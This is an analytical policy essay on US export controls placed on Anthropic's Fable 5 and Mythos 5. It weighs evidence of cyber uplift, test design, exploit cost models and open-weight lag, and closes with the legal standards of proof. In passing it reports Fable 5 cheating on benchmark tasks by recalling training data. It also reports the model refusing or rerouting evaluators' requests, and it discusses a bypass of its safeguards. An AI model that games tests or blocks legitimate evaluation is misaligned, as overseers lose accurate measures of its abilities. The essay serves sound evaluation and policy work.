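While the controls were in force, Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce Amazon's findings. It reported that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The eight it named were five Claude models (from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

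If these results are right, Amazon's report contained no evidence of uplift, because an attacker could have got the same exploit from a model that the order didn't cover. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore couldn't keep the exploit from anyone with a copy of Kimi.

The reruns show much less about harder targets. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, so its success suggests that the demonstration was easy. Anthropic says the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, but Amazon's tasks were too easy to reveal that advantage, so they couldn't show whether the bypass gave users access to it.

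Anthropic also didn't publish how many attempts each model had, what the attempts cost or whether the testers showed the older models where to look, all of which a reader would need to judge the comparison. A model that "could identify" a flaw might find it every time or only once in fifty tries.

Some of the models may have remembered the flaws from training. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks and found that it cheated on 29, nearly always by recalling material from its training (*Claude Fable 5 take two*). Older models could likewise have recalled the publicly known flaws in Amazon's tests, but not the planted ones. Separate results for the planted flaws would therefore be more informative, but Anthropic didn't give any.

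Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a rerun. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* mentions that security experts were asked to validate Amazon's claims before the order, but confirming that a bypass works doesn't show whether older models can do the same thing without a bypass. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards.

Amazon may already have part of the answer, because its researchers gave the same requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, according to Luta Security. Moussouris doesn't say how well Opus did. thezvi writes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did exactly what Fable 5 did, but he hadn't read the report and relied on what Moussouris and Anthropic had said about it.

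An outside group would have trouble testing Fable 5 itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent evaluators couldn't test the model fully because it refused some of their requests or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some also held back their private test questions because Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days. But checking Anthropic's claim requires only the older models and Amazon's test programs. Amazon has the programs, and CAISI could presumably get them. Because both could so easily show if the claim was false, it is more credible than most claims companies make about their own products.

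In a post that also appears as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, described the guardrails' most important objective as keeping adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". That is a more serious threat than the flaws in the report, and flaws that Haiku 4.5 can exploit are a poor test of whether the guardrails prevent it.

### How hints flatter an older model

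A similar dispute began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and outsiders tried to reproduce its discoveries with cheaper models. Their results differed mainly because they gave the models different amounts of help.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an article for the security company AISLE, Fort showed eight small models the faulty functions (short sections of a program that each do one job) from FreeBSD and OpenBSD. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model explained the flaw fully and another came close.

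These models had a lot of help. Fort had picked the right function out of an entire operating system and told the models where that function's data came from. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the OpenBSD question also directed them to the arithmetic behind the flaw. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had started with the whole program and an instruction to find a vulnerability.

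Fort later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model judged both versions correctly every time. A test that contains only vulnerable code would miss these errors, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable would pass it.

False alarms are a much bigger problem when nobody has narrowed the search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is faulty. A model that always recognises the faulty function but also flags 1% of the others would report about 101 flaws, about 100 of which wouldn't exist. The repaired FreeBSD function is an unusually hard case because it looks so much like the faulty one, so the models' usual false-alarm rate is probably well below two thirds. But even a 1% rate would leave the attacker with a lot of checking to do.

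Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured the effect of narrowing the search. The company, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five models on the same two flaws, with eight runs per model in each test. When the models had the whole file, only one of 40 runs named the faulty OpenBSD function as its main finding, and two of 40 named the faulty FreeBSD function as their main finding and also identified how the flaw worked. When given just the faulty FreeBSD function, two of the same models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, identified how the flaw worked in all 16 of their runs.

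Semgrep's test doesn't prove that older models can't find these flaws in a whole file. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file runs, but a model with a 31% chance of finding it in each run would still miss it all eight times about 5% of the time. Semgrep also never ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions. Anthropic needed about a thousand runs to search OpenBSD, though it spread them over many files.

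Fort has a good reply to the complaint about hints. He argues that the advantage lies in the whole system around a model, and that a well-built system can do the narrowing itself by splitting a program into functions, sending the suspicious ones to a cheap model and filtering out the false alarms. AISLE later used such a system to find the FreeBSD flaw again with small models, though it didn't claim to have found the OpenBSD one. Fort also says that AISLE's system found six more vulnerabilities in cURL after Mythos Preview had scanned the program and the maintainers had fixed the flaws from that scan. AISLE sells this system, but the six vulnerabilities have entries in the public register, so they are better evidence than his tests on isolated functions.

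A hint therefore belongs in the baseline if it comes from software the attacker could obtain. A hint from someone who already knows the answer makes the older model look better than it is. A skilled gang might build a system like AISLE's, but a novice with a chatbot probably couldn't, so the same model could give the novice much more uplift.

Fort's tests also did not involve building or running an exploit. He asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans, but none of the models proposed the method that Mythos Preview had used to get around a limit on how much data the flaw let it send. Fort acknowledges that Mythos-class models may be ahead at exploitation, the step that governments worry about most.

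### A test that could reveal uplift

thezvi's proposed contest between older models and Fable 5 with the bypass avoids the main weaknesses of the reruns. Its targets are unrepaired flaws that had defeated the older models, so those models are unlikely to do just as well simply because the task is easy. The flaws aren't public, so no model can remember them from its training. Nobody tells the participants where to look, so the older models don't benefit from a hint that real attackers wouldn't have.

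Adding a group using Mythos 5 would make the results easier to interpret. If Fable 5 with the bypass did about as well as Mythos 5, the safeguards would have failed badly. A result between those of Mythos 5 and the older models would show how much of the dangerous capability the bypass had made available.

If the organisers choose targets on which older models failed, they may include flaws that those models can sometimes exploit. Suppose GPT-5.5 would exploit a certain flaw in one attempt out of five. It would have an 80% chance of failing a single trial, and the flaw would then be wrongly listed as one it can't exploit. The organisers should therefore require many failures before they choose a target, and they should give the older models new attempts in the experiment itself. Even then, the result would apply only to unusually difficult flaws. To learn how much the bypass helps against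 ordinary software, they would need a random sample of targets.

All the groups should also use the same harness, or each should use the one that suits its model best. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 produced working code 12.8 percentage points more often in the coding tool Cursor than in Anthropic's Claude Code. A gap that large could easily be mistaken for a difference between models.

In June, Anthropic had a large stock of unrepaired software flaws, and testers could have worked on isolated copies of the affected programs after warning their maintainers. The experiment would be slightly harder now, because Anthropic would have to restore the June version of the safeguards. The government could have set a rule in advance, for example that Fable 5 would stay off the market if the bypass raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. That would have kept either side from interpreting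 the result to fit what it already believed.

### What an exploit costs

The claim that an older model "can do it too" may be true and still hide a large uplift. Take an invented case in which an old model writes a working exploit in 2% of attempts, at $50 an attempt, and a new model does so in 20% of attempts, at $100 each. In 100 attempts, the old model succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

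A developer could then report truthfully that the old model had written the exploit, but the new model would produce exploits at a fifth of the average cost. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an exploit costs *c*/*p* on average. An attempt with the old model costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, so an exploit costs $2,500 on average. An attempt with the new model costs $100 but succeeds 20% of the time, so the average is $500.

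The uplift from a model depends on the attacker's budget. An attacker with budget $B$ can afford $B/c$ attempts at a cost of $c$ each. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{B/c}$.

| Budget | Old model | New model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4% | 20% | 16 points |
| $500 | 18% | 67% | 49 points |
| $1,000 | 33% | 89% | 56 points |
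| $5,000 | 87% | almost 100% | 13 points |

An attacker with $100 can't do much with either model, and one with $5,000 will probably succeed with either. The new model makes the most difference to attackers with budgets in between. A test with a very large budget could therefore suggest that the new model hardly matters, even though it would matter a lot to a small criminal gang.

The last row also applies only to an attacker who wants one exploit. For $5,000, a gang that wants as many as possible can expect two from the old model and ten from the new one. Whatever its budget, the gang can still expect five times as many exploits from the new model.

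The example leaves out the cost of checking whether each attempt worked. If a person checks each attempt for $100, the old model's average cost rises to $7,500 per exploit, because someone has to check 50 attempts to find one success. The new model's cost rises only to $1,000. The essay on Mythos's capabilities cites an experiment by the hacker LiveOverflow, who found that small models can match large ones at finding flaws if he runs them several times. He didn't measure false alarms, so the small models might compare less well once someone has to check their reports.

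Speed can matter more than cost. Suppose the old model needs two weeks to produce an exploit for a newly patched flaw and the new model needs one day. If most users install the patch within a week, only the new model produces the exploit while most of them are still exposed. A comparison that gave both models a month would not show this difference.

Reliability matters most when the attacker has only one chance, as may be the case on a bank's live network. The success rates per attempt to compare are then 2% and 20%, however cheap the old model's attempts are.

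A stronger model isn't always the cheaper way to get an exploit. If an attempt with the new model cost $1,500, an exploit would cost $7,500 on average, and a sensible attacker would use the old model. The same essay notes that GPT-5.5 is much cheaper to run than Mythos Preview, and that the security company XBOW considers GPT-5.5 probably the better choice for most purposes. This comparison doesn't apply to work that the old model can't do at all, because no number of attempts will produce an exploit. Taking full control of Chrome's engine may be close to such a case, since none of the public models that Lee and Brumley tested achieved it in their standard set-up.

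### Trials with people

The most direct way to find out what people can do with a model is a randomised trial. Comparing models with each other doesn't show this. In a trial, chance decides who gets the model, so the groups with and without it are otherwise alike on average.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks in a test environment. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant,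 so chance could plausibly explain them.

The trial doesn't rule out uplift from the models. If a trial had 40 novices in each group, and 8 succeeded without AI and 15 with it, the difference would be 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +37. Those results would be consistent with a useless model or with one that nearly triples the number of successful novices. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, the opposite of the problem with Amazon's tasks, so those attacks couldn't reveal smaller improvements.

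Novices gained most on the first steps. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave these participants some basic skills and the motivation to keep going. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences could also be due to chance. Half of the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured uplift with safeguards on, and it might have found more without them.

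Sperisen and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the trial, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants were allowed eight hours. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in mostly when a program froze. In one case, a model used progress that another model had left on the target, which is realistic but means not every run was a fair test.

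This follow-up had no control group and no novices, so it isn't a second trial. The researchers had so little to do that they reasonably infer anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. The follow-up also shows how quickly a baseline can go out of date. By June, a fair estimate of Fable 5's uplift for novices would have required comparing it with agents like these, which were already on sale, rather than with the chatbots of 2025.

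A smaller study found a clearer effect on how far novices got. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave some of their 38 participants AI-written code and let the others use only the internet. Over 101 attempts at eight tasks, people with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. A separate analysis that compared results task by task also found a benefit, but it wasn't statistically significant. An attacker who gets a step further may still not complete the attack, and the extra step helps little if a later one is impossible.

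Among people who worked both with and without the code, the weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best ones. Some of this could be luck, since people who do unusually badly the first time tend to do better the next, whatever tools they have.

Other evidence suggests that experts gain more. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which the 120 teams that used AI agents had a significantly higher completion rate than the 958 human-only teams. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may already have been different, but the pattern fits *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration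 in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which found that experts gave models detailed, effective instructions, while novices' poor instructions led to errors and failed tasks.

These findings may be compatible. A novice can learn enough from a model to complete an easy task, but a hard task requires someone who can direct the model and notice its mistakes. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) found both effects in a study of people analysing compiled programs. With AI, novices understood the programs as well as experts did, but AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities because its false alarms misled people.

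Agents that run and test their own code could reduce experts' advantage over novices, because the novice no longer has to judge whether an answer is right. If the agent does nearly everything, the user's skill matters little, and a trial with people would produce about the same result as a test of the model alone. Sperisen and colleagues' results suggest that this has already happened for simple, undefended targets. It may not have happened for the hardened systems that, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, still required human experts.

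None of these studies used a Mythos-class model, so nobody has published a direct measurement of how much Fable 5 or Mythos 5 helps human attackers. A trial could give novices and experts either Mythos 5 or the best public agent, with the same targets, time and money. Sperisen and colleagues would add defenders who can notice an attack and respond, since the newest models are starting to solve every challenge that has no defenders.

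The same methods can measure what defenders lose when a government restricts a model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a trial in which freelance developers repair flaws under time pressure, each working both with and without a model's help. This design reduces the distortion from differences in skill between developers, and the researchers calculate that they need 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Governments can't tell whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model by measuring only attackers' uplift. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more in the long run, but concedes that attackers could have the advantage at first.

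## How long a restriction keeps a capability from attackers

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. A measurement of uplift applies only to the time when it was made, because uplift changes as other tools improve.

Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that a great many programs contain, shows how a bypass can become less serious over time. If a bypass had let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, it would have been serious, but the same output would score zero today.

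Log4Shell is an easy case because the model's advantage on that one flaw ended when it became public. Officials who restrict a model usually worry about a general ability to find and exploit flaws, which other models match gradually, at some tasks sooner than at others. Open-weight models matter most here, since a rival's hosted model comes with its own safeguards.

### How far behind open-weight models are

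AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. AISI tested two leading Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks such as exploiting a flaw or analysing a compiled program, with five attempts at each. It then looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The open-weight models of early and mid-2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

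The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier when it came out. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. AISI didn't tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

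A bigger limit is that the estimate gives the age of the closed models that open-weight models have already matched, whereas an official restricting a model wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match it. The two intervals are equal only if progress is steady. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar ones.

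Results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, show how much the delay depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished the simulated network in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the top level, on any of Lee and Brumley's 41 flaws in Chrome's engine. The best models did so on 20 of the flaws on average.

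| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network, average progress | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Nearly 7 months |
| Simulated network, first complete attack | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 3 months |
| Full exploit of Chrome's engine | Kimi K3 failed, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Still open after 3 months |

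An official would conclude that by late July a restriction on Mythos-class models had lost some of its value against automated attacks on small, badly defended networks, but would not conclude the same about new exploits for a hardened browser.

Open-weight models may already be as good as closed ones at some kinds of bug finding. In November, the security firm A Security had seven models look for flaws it had planted in web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, two open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones from Google, OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per finding, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models worked inside A Security's own attack software with a list of leads to follow, and the comparison didn't include any of Anthropic's models.

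The newest general estimate of the cyber gap is a little longer than GLM-5.2's four months on the short tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, is 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI finds that the gap on its index of general ability has averaged only four months since January. The methods behind the two cyber estimates differ too much to show that the cyber gap has grown since AISI's test, but it doesn't seem to be closing quickly.

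US officials could have made their own rough estimate before the June order. On 4 June, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait of AISI thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. On that estimate, open models would match Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, between September and November. Officials could therefore have expected a mid-June order to gain three to five months, because part of the lag had already passed. That forecast may have been slightly pessimistic, because if Barry's months count back from August, GLM-5.3 was at the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

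### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders who have the restricted model can use it to repair flaws, and defenders without the model can do much of the work that stops ordinary break-ins. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, lists problems to fix: exposed administrator pages, missing second login checks, software with known flaws, accounts with too many rights, and broken logging. Logging is especially useful now. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in March that attacks by AI models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

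A company can do most of the work of securing its systems in four months if it starts immediately. It probably can't replace old hospital equipment or factory controllers that no longer get security updates in that time. A delay doesn't help organizations that don't use it to improve their security. The victims of WannaCry, for example, hadn't installed an update that was already available.

Restrictions delay some attackers more than others. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a state agency or a rich gang may steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers or buy access through a middleman. Small defenders often have none of these options, so a restriction may delay them longer than it delays the most capable attackers. A restriction works best against opportunistic criminals, who have the fewest alternatives.

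Commey sets out a mathematical model of giving defenders a head start. The head start succeeds only if they have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model's general release. Suppose attackers take $a$ months on average to find a substitute, and defenders take $d$ months on average to protect themselves. If the chance of finishing in any given week stays constant for each side, and no general release is planned, then

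$$P(\text{defenders finish first}) = \frac{a}{a+d}.$$

With six months for attackers and three for defenders, the chance is 67%. If the defenders need a year, it falls to 33%.

A scheduled release can shorten the head start much more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. If Z.ai had instead used those two weeks to give defenders the model first, they would have had only about a 14% chance of finishing in time, assuming the same averages of six and three months.

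The formula suits theft better than open-weight releases, because it treats the two sides' waiting times as independent. When a company publishes a strong model, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. After such a release, the outcome depends on who can act on it faster, and a critic quoted in the same article says a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week while a hospital can't.

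### The foreign availability test

US export control law already has a procedure for controls that foreign supply has made pointless. Under BIS's *Part 768*, the Commerce Secretary can find "foreign availability" when a country can get enough of an item of comparable quality from a non-US source to make the American control ineffective. The Secretary must then lift the national security control or approve the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can override the finding, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to end the foreign supply.

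The procedure is so old that its text refers to COCOM, the Western allies' Cold War committee on exports, and lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as "controlled countries" alongside Russia and China. Some of it still fits AI models surprisingly well. Quantity, for example, is hardly a problem with an open-weight model, because anyone can copy it and the only limit is the computing power to run it.

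Comparable quality is harder to judge. The two items have to be alike in function, performance and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks, yet the newer Kimi K3 performed far worse than the best models on Chrome exploits. The purpose of the control determines which comparison counts, and Lutnick's letter didn't specify the security concern.

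Requiring a foreign source would also exclude most of Anthropic's evidence. Seven of the eight models Anthropic named as able to reproduce Fable 5's exploit demonstration were American, so only Kimi could have supported a claim of foreign availability. A sufficient quantity for a controlled country means enough to meet its military needs, which helps little in deciding whether a criminal gang has a substitute.

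The regulation is also hard to apply to hosted models because it was written for goods that don't refuse their owners' instructions. Anthropic can block a Fable 5 user's request or close the account, while someone with a copy of Kimi can use it in private and remove its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 will help with exploit development even with its built-in safeguards in place. A less capable open-weight model might therefore be more useful to an attacker than Fable 5 as released.

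Part 768 probably didn't apply to the June order. It covers items only to the extent that the government controls them for national security, which the regulation treats separately from foreign policy controls. The main rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses. Part 768 would also have been too slow, because the Secretary has four months to decide after a company submits evidence, and the June controls lasted 18 days. There is no public sign that Anthropic made a submission or that the department assessed foreign supply on its own initiative. But officials didn't need a formal procedure to consider foreign supply. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July.

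### When every step is small

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large total change. Suppose a certain budget buys 10 working exploits with today's tools, and six hosted models then come out, each raising that number by 20%. No single release looks alarming, but after the sixth, the same budget buys $10 \times 1.2^6 \approx 30$ exploits, three times as many as today.

The result depends on the baseline:

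- A **latest-model baseline** is the best model already on sale.
- A **fixed baseline** is the set of tools that existed on a chosen date.
- A **cumulative baseline** is what attackers would have now if none of the hosted models since that date had come out.

To work out the last of these, suppose open-weight models always trail by two releases and would have improved at the same pace anyway.

| Release | Exploits for the same budget | Gain over latest model | Gain over fixed baseline | Gain over cumulative baseline |
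|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14 | 20% | 44% | 44% |
| 4 | 21 | 20% | 107% | 44% |
| 6 | 30 | 20% | 199% | 44% |

A rule that restricts any model with a gain of more than 50% would allow all six models under the latest-model baseline. Under the fixed baseline, it would restrict the third and every later model, even after attackers could download an equally capable one. Under the cumulative baseline, the gain grows only if hosted models pull further ahead of what attackers could otherwise get. This gain is also the hardest to estimate. If open-weight developers train their models on hosted models' answers, they would have made less progress without the hosted models, and the true gain after six releases would be between 44% and 199%.

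A government deciding about one model should use the latest-model baseline, because the older models will stay on sale whatever it decides. It should use the cumulative baseline when it sets a policy for all models of a certain strength, because otherwise it could approve every step without considering the total. The fixed baseline is useful mainly for telling defenders how much the danger has grown.

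Actual progress has been fast enough for this to matter within a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, six successive 20% increases take about seven and a half months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, though longer tasks don't translate directly into more harm. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the doubling time at 5.7 months and found that open-weight models lag closed ones by the same amount. If both figures are right, the best closed models can handle tasks about twice as long as the best open-weight models.

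Developers' own rules can have the same weakness. Anthropic intends to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and sees a benefit in letting it find the rest. This rule is sensible for one company, but if every developer followed it, each could loosen its safeguards after a rival's release, and the looser model would then become part of the baseline for the others.

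### Restricting one company among several

Saxe, who opposes restrictions on both open and closed models, argues that attackers can already take an open-weight model, remove its safety training and train it further for hacking. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models because the developers monitor their use and block attackers. If he is right, an order against one American company mostly inconveniences its legitimate customers.

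The administration replied that no other model met the bar set by Mythos. The official who told Axios this said the bar was meant to ensure that the government's own national security systems were hardened enough for models at that level. That purpose is coherent, and it gives the restriction a natural end, which is when those systems are hardened enough.

If the official was right about the bar, the order would delay attackers by roughly the length of Anthropic's lead. Suppose a rival's hosted model catches up after two months and an open-weight model after six. An order covering only Anthropic's model would delay attackers by two months, or somewhat longer if the rival's safeguards work. Covering the rival's model too would extend the delay to as much as six months.

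The size of Anthropic's lead in June depended on the task. Mythos Preview was far ahead of public models at taking over Chrome's engine, but GPT-5.5 had nearly matched it in Wang and colleagues' looser count of exploits. AISI did too few runs on its simulated network to rank the two models. The administration's judgement was therefore reasonable for the hardest exploits but doubtful for much else.

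Any lead at network attacks didn't last long. By the time UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, four publicly released closed models had completed the network, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI published results from a much harder simulated network, which has automated endpoint protection and no deliberately planted route for an attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research domain in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and there were no human defenders, so the results reflect underlying capability. Still, an order that named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would by then have left out two models with the kind of ability that officials had feared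 in June.

A general bar would avoid that problem among American companies, but it wouldn't reach foreign developers who publish their weights. The White House's voluntary review of new models covers certain closed models but has so far left out open-source ones, according to The Next Web. Chinese companies may slow the spread of the capability themselves. Tencent weakened Hy4's cyber functions, and Alibaba withheld its flagship model's weights. Unless other developers do the same, an American restriction can keep the capability from attackers only until open-weight models catch up, even if it applies equally to every American company.

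## Legal standards of proof and who must meet them

The law determines how much evidence officials need for their estimate of a model's danger before they may restrict it. In June, US export law required very little.

### From suspicion to near-certainty

American lawyers use a rough ladder of standards.

| Standard | What it takes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that would make a sensible person suspicious | A police officer briefly stops someone in the street |
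| Substantial evidence | Enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion | A court reviews an agency's findings |
| More likely than not | A probability above 50% | One company sues another for damages |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A claim that is highly probable | A state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital |

Only "more likely than not" has an agreed numerical threshold. In the earlier invented example, officials who heard of a minor bypass put the chance that Fable 5 had a serious one at 14%. That might count as reasonable suspicion, because a specific fact supports it, but it is far below "more likely than not". If they had heard of a bypass that did something harmful and new, they would have put the chance at 74%, which is enough to win an ordinary lawsuit but probably not enough to meet the "clear and convincing evidence" standard.

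The substantial evidence standard fits the ladder awkwardly because courts mainly use it to review someone else's decision. A judge asks whether a reasonable official could have reached the conclusion, so the same file may support two opposite decisions. Congress has written this test into many laws. For example, an energy statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 8412* forbids courts to affirm an order unless substantial evidence supports it. The export provisions behind the June letter contain no such language.

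It also matters which claim the evidence has to support. Officials could have clear and convincing evidence of a 5% chance that Fable 5 will help a foreign agency break into a power company, even though it probably won't. The export rule used in June is about risk, so the government could satisfy it without showing that harm was probable. How large the risk must be to justify a measure depends on the burden that measure would impose.

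### Why urgent orders can rest on less

An authority that waits for a full hearing may act too late. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to destroy food they judged unfit to eat without first giving the owner a hearing. The owner could sue afterwards.

In an emergency, export law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stop a company's exports before holding a hearing. To issue this temporary denial order, BIS must show that it is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. Under an earlier export statute, which Justia reproduces, an order survived an appeal only if it was "reasonable to believe" that the public interest required it. This is a low standard, but the current regulation (15 CFR 766.24) limits the initial order to 180 days and requires BIS to justify any extension.

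Judges also act on less proof when a case is urgent. In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic after finding that the company was likely to win, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). She did not rule on the case itself until August, after both sides had argued it fully.

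A weak standard of proof is easier to accept when the order is short and a better-informed decision follows. The June letter had no end date and was to stay in force until BIS revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The controls lasted only 18 days, but the letter did not require the department to look for better evidence by any date.

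### What the June letter had to establish

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters cover specific customers, and a public rule often follows.

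The letter to Anthropic covered far more, requiring an individual licence for any transfer of either model abroad, or to a foreign person (roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident) even inside the United States.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It gives informing a person that a licence is required as an example of such a control, which supports the use of a letter. But the section covers technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members asked whether the department had followed the required process for these models and, if not,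 what allowed it to bypass that process. Kessler's point that "is informed" letters don't need the review that licence applications get doesn't answer this question, because reviewing an application and identifying a technology are separate procedures.

The second ground was 15 CFR 744.22, the rule on military intelligence. Paragraph (a), reproduced in PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, applies when an exporter has "knowledge" that an item is intended for a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. Paragraph (b), which Lutnick used, sets a much lower threshold. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency may require a licence for "specific exports" when there is "an unacceptable risk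 of use in, or diversion to" such a use or user. The rule covers six named countries (Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela) and a few others under heavy US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

The letter did state the required conclusion. In it, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries of concern could get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. The rule doesn't define "unacceptable" or specify what evidence officials need.

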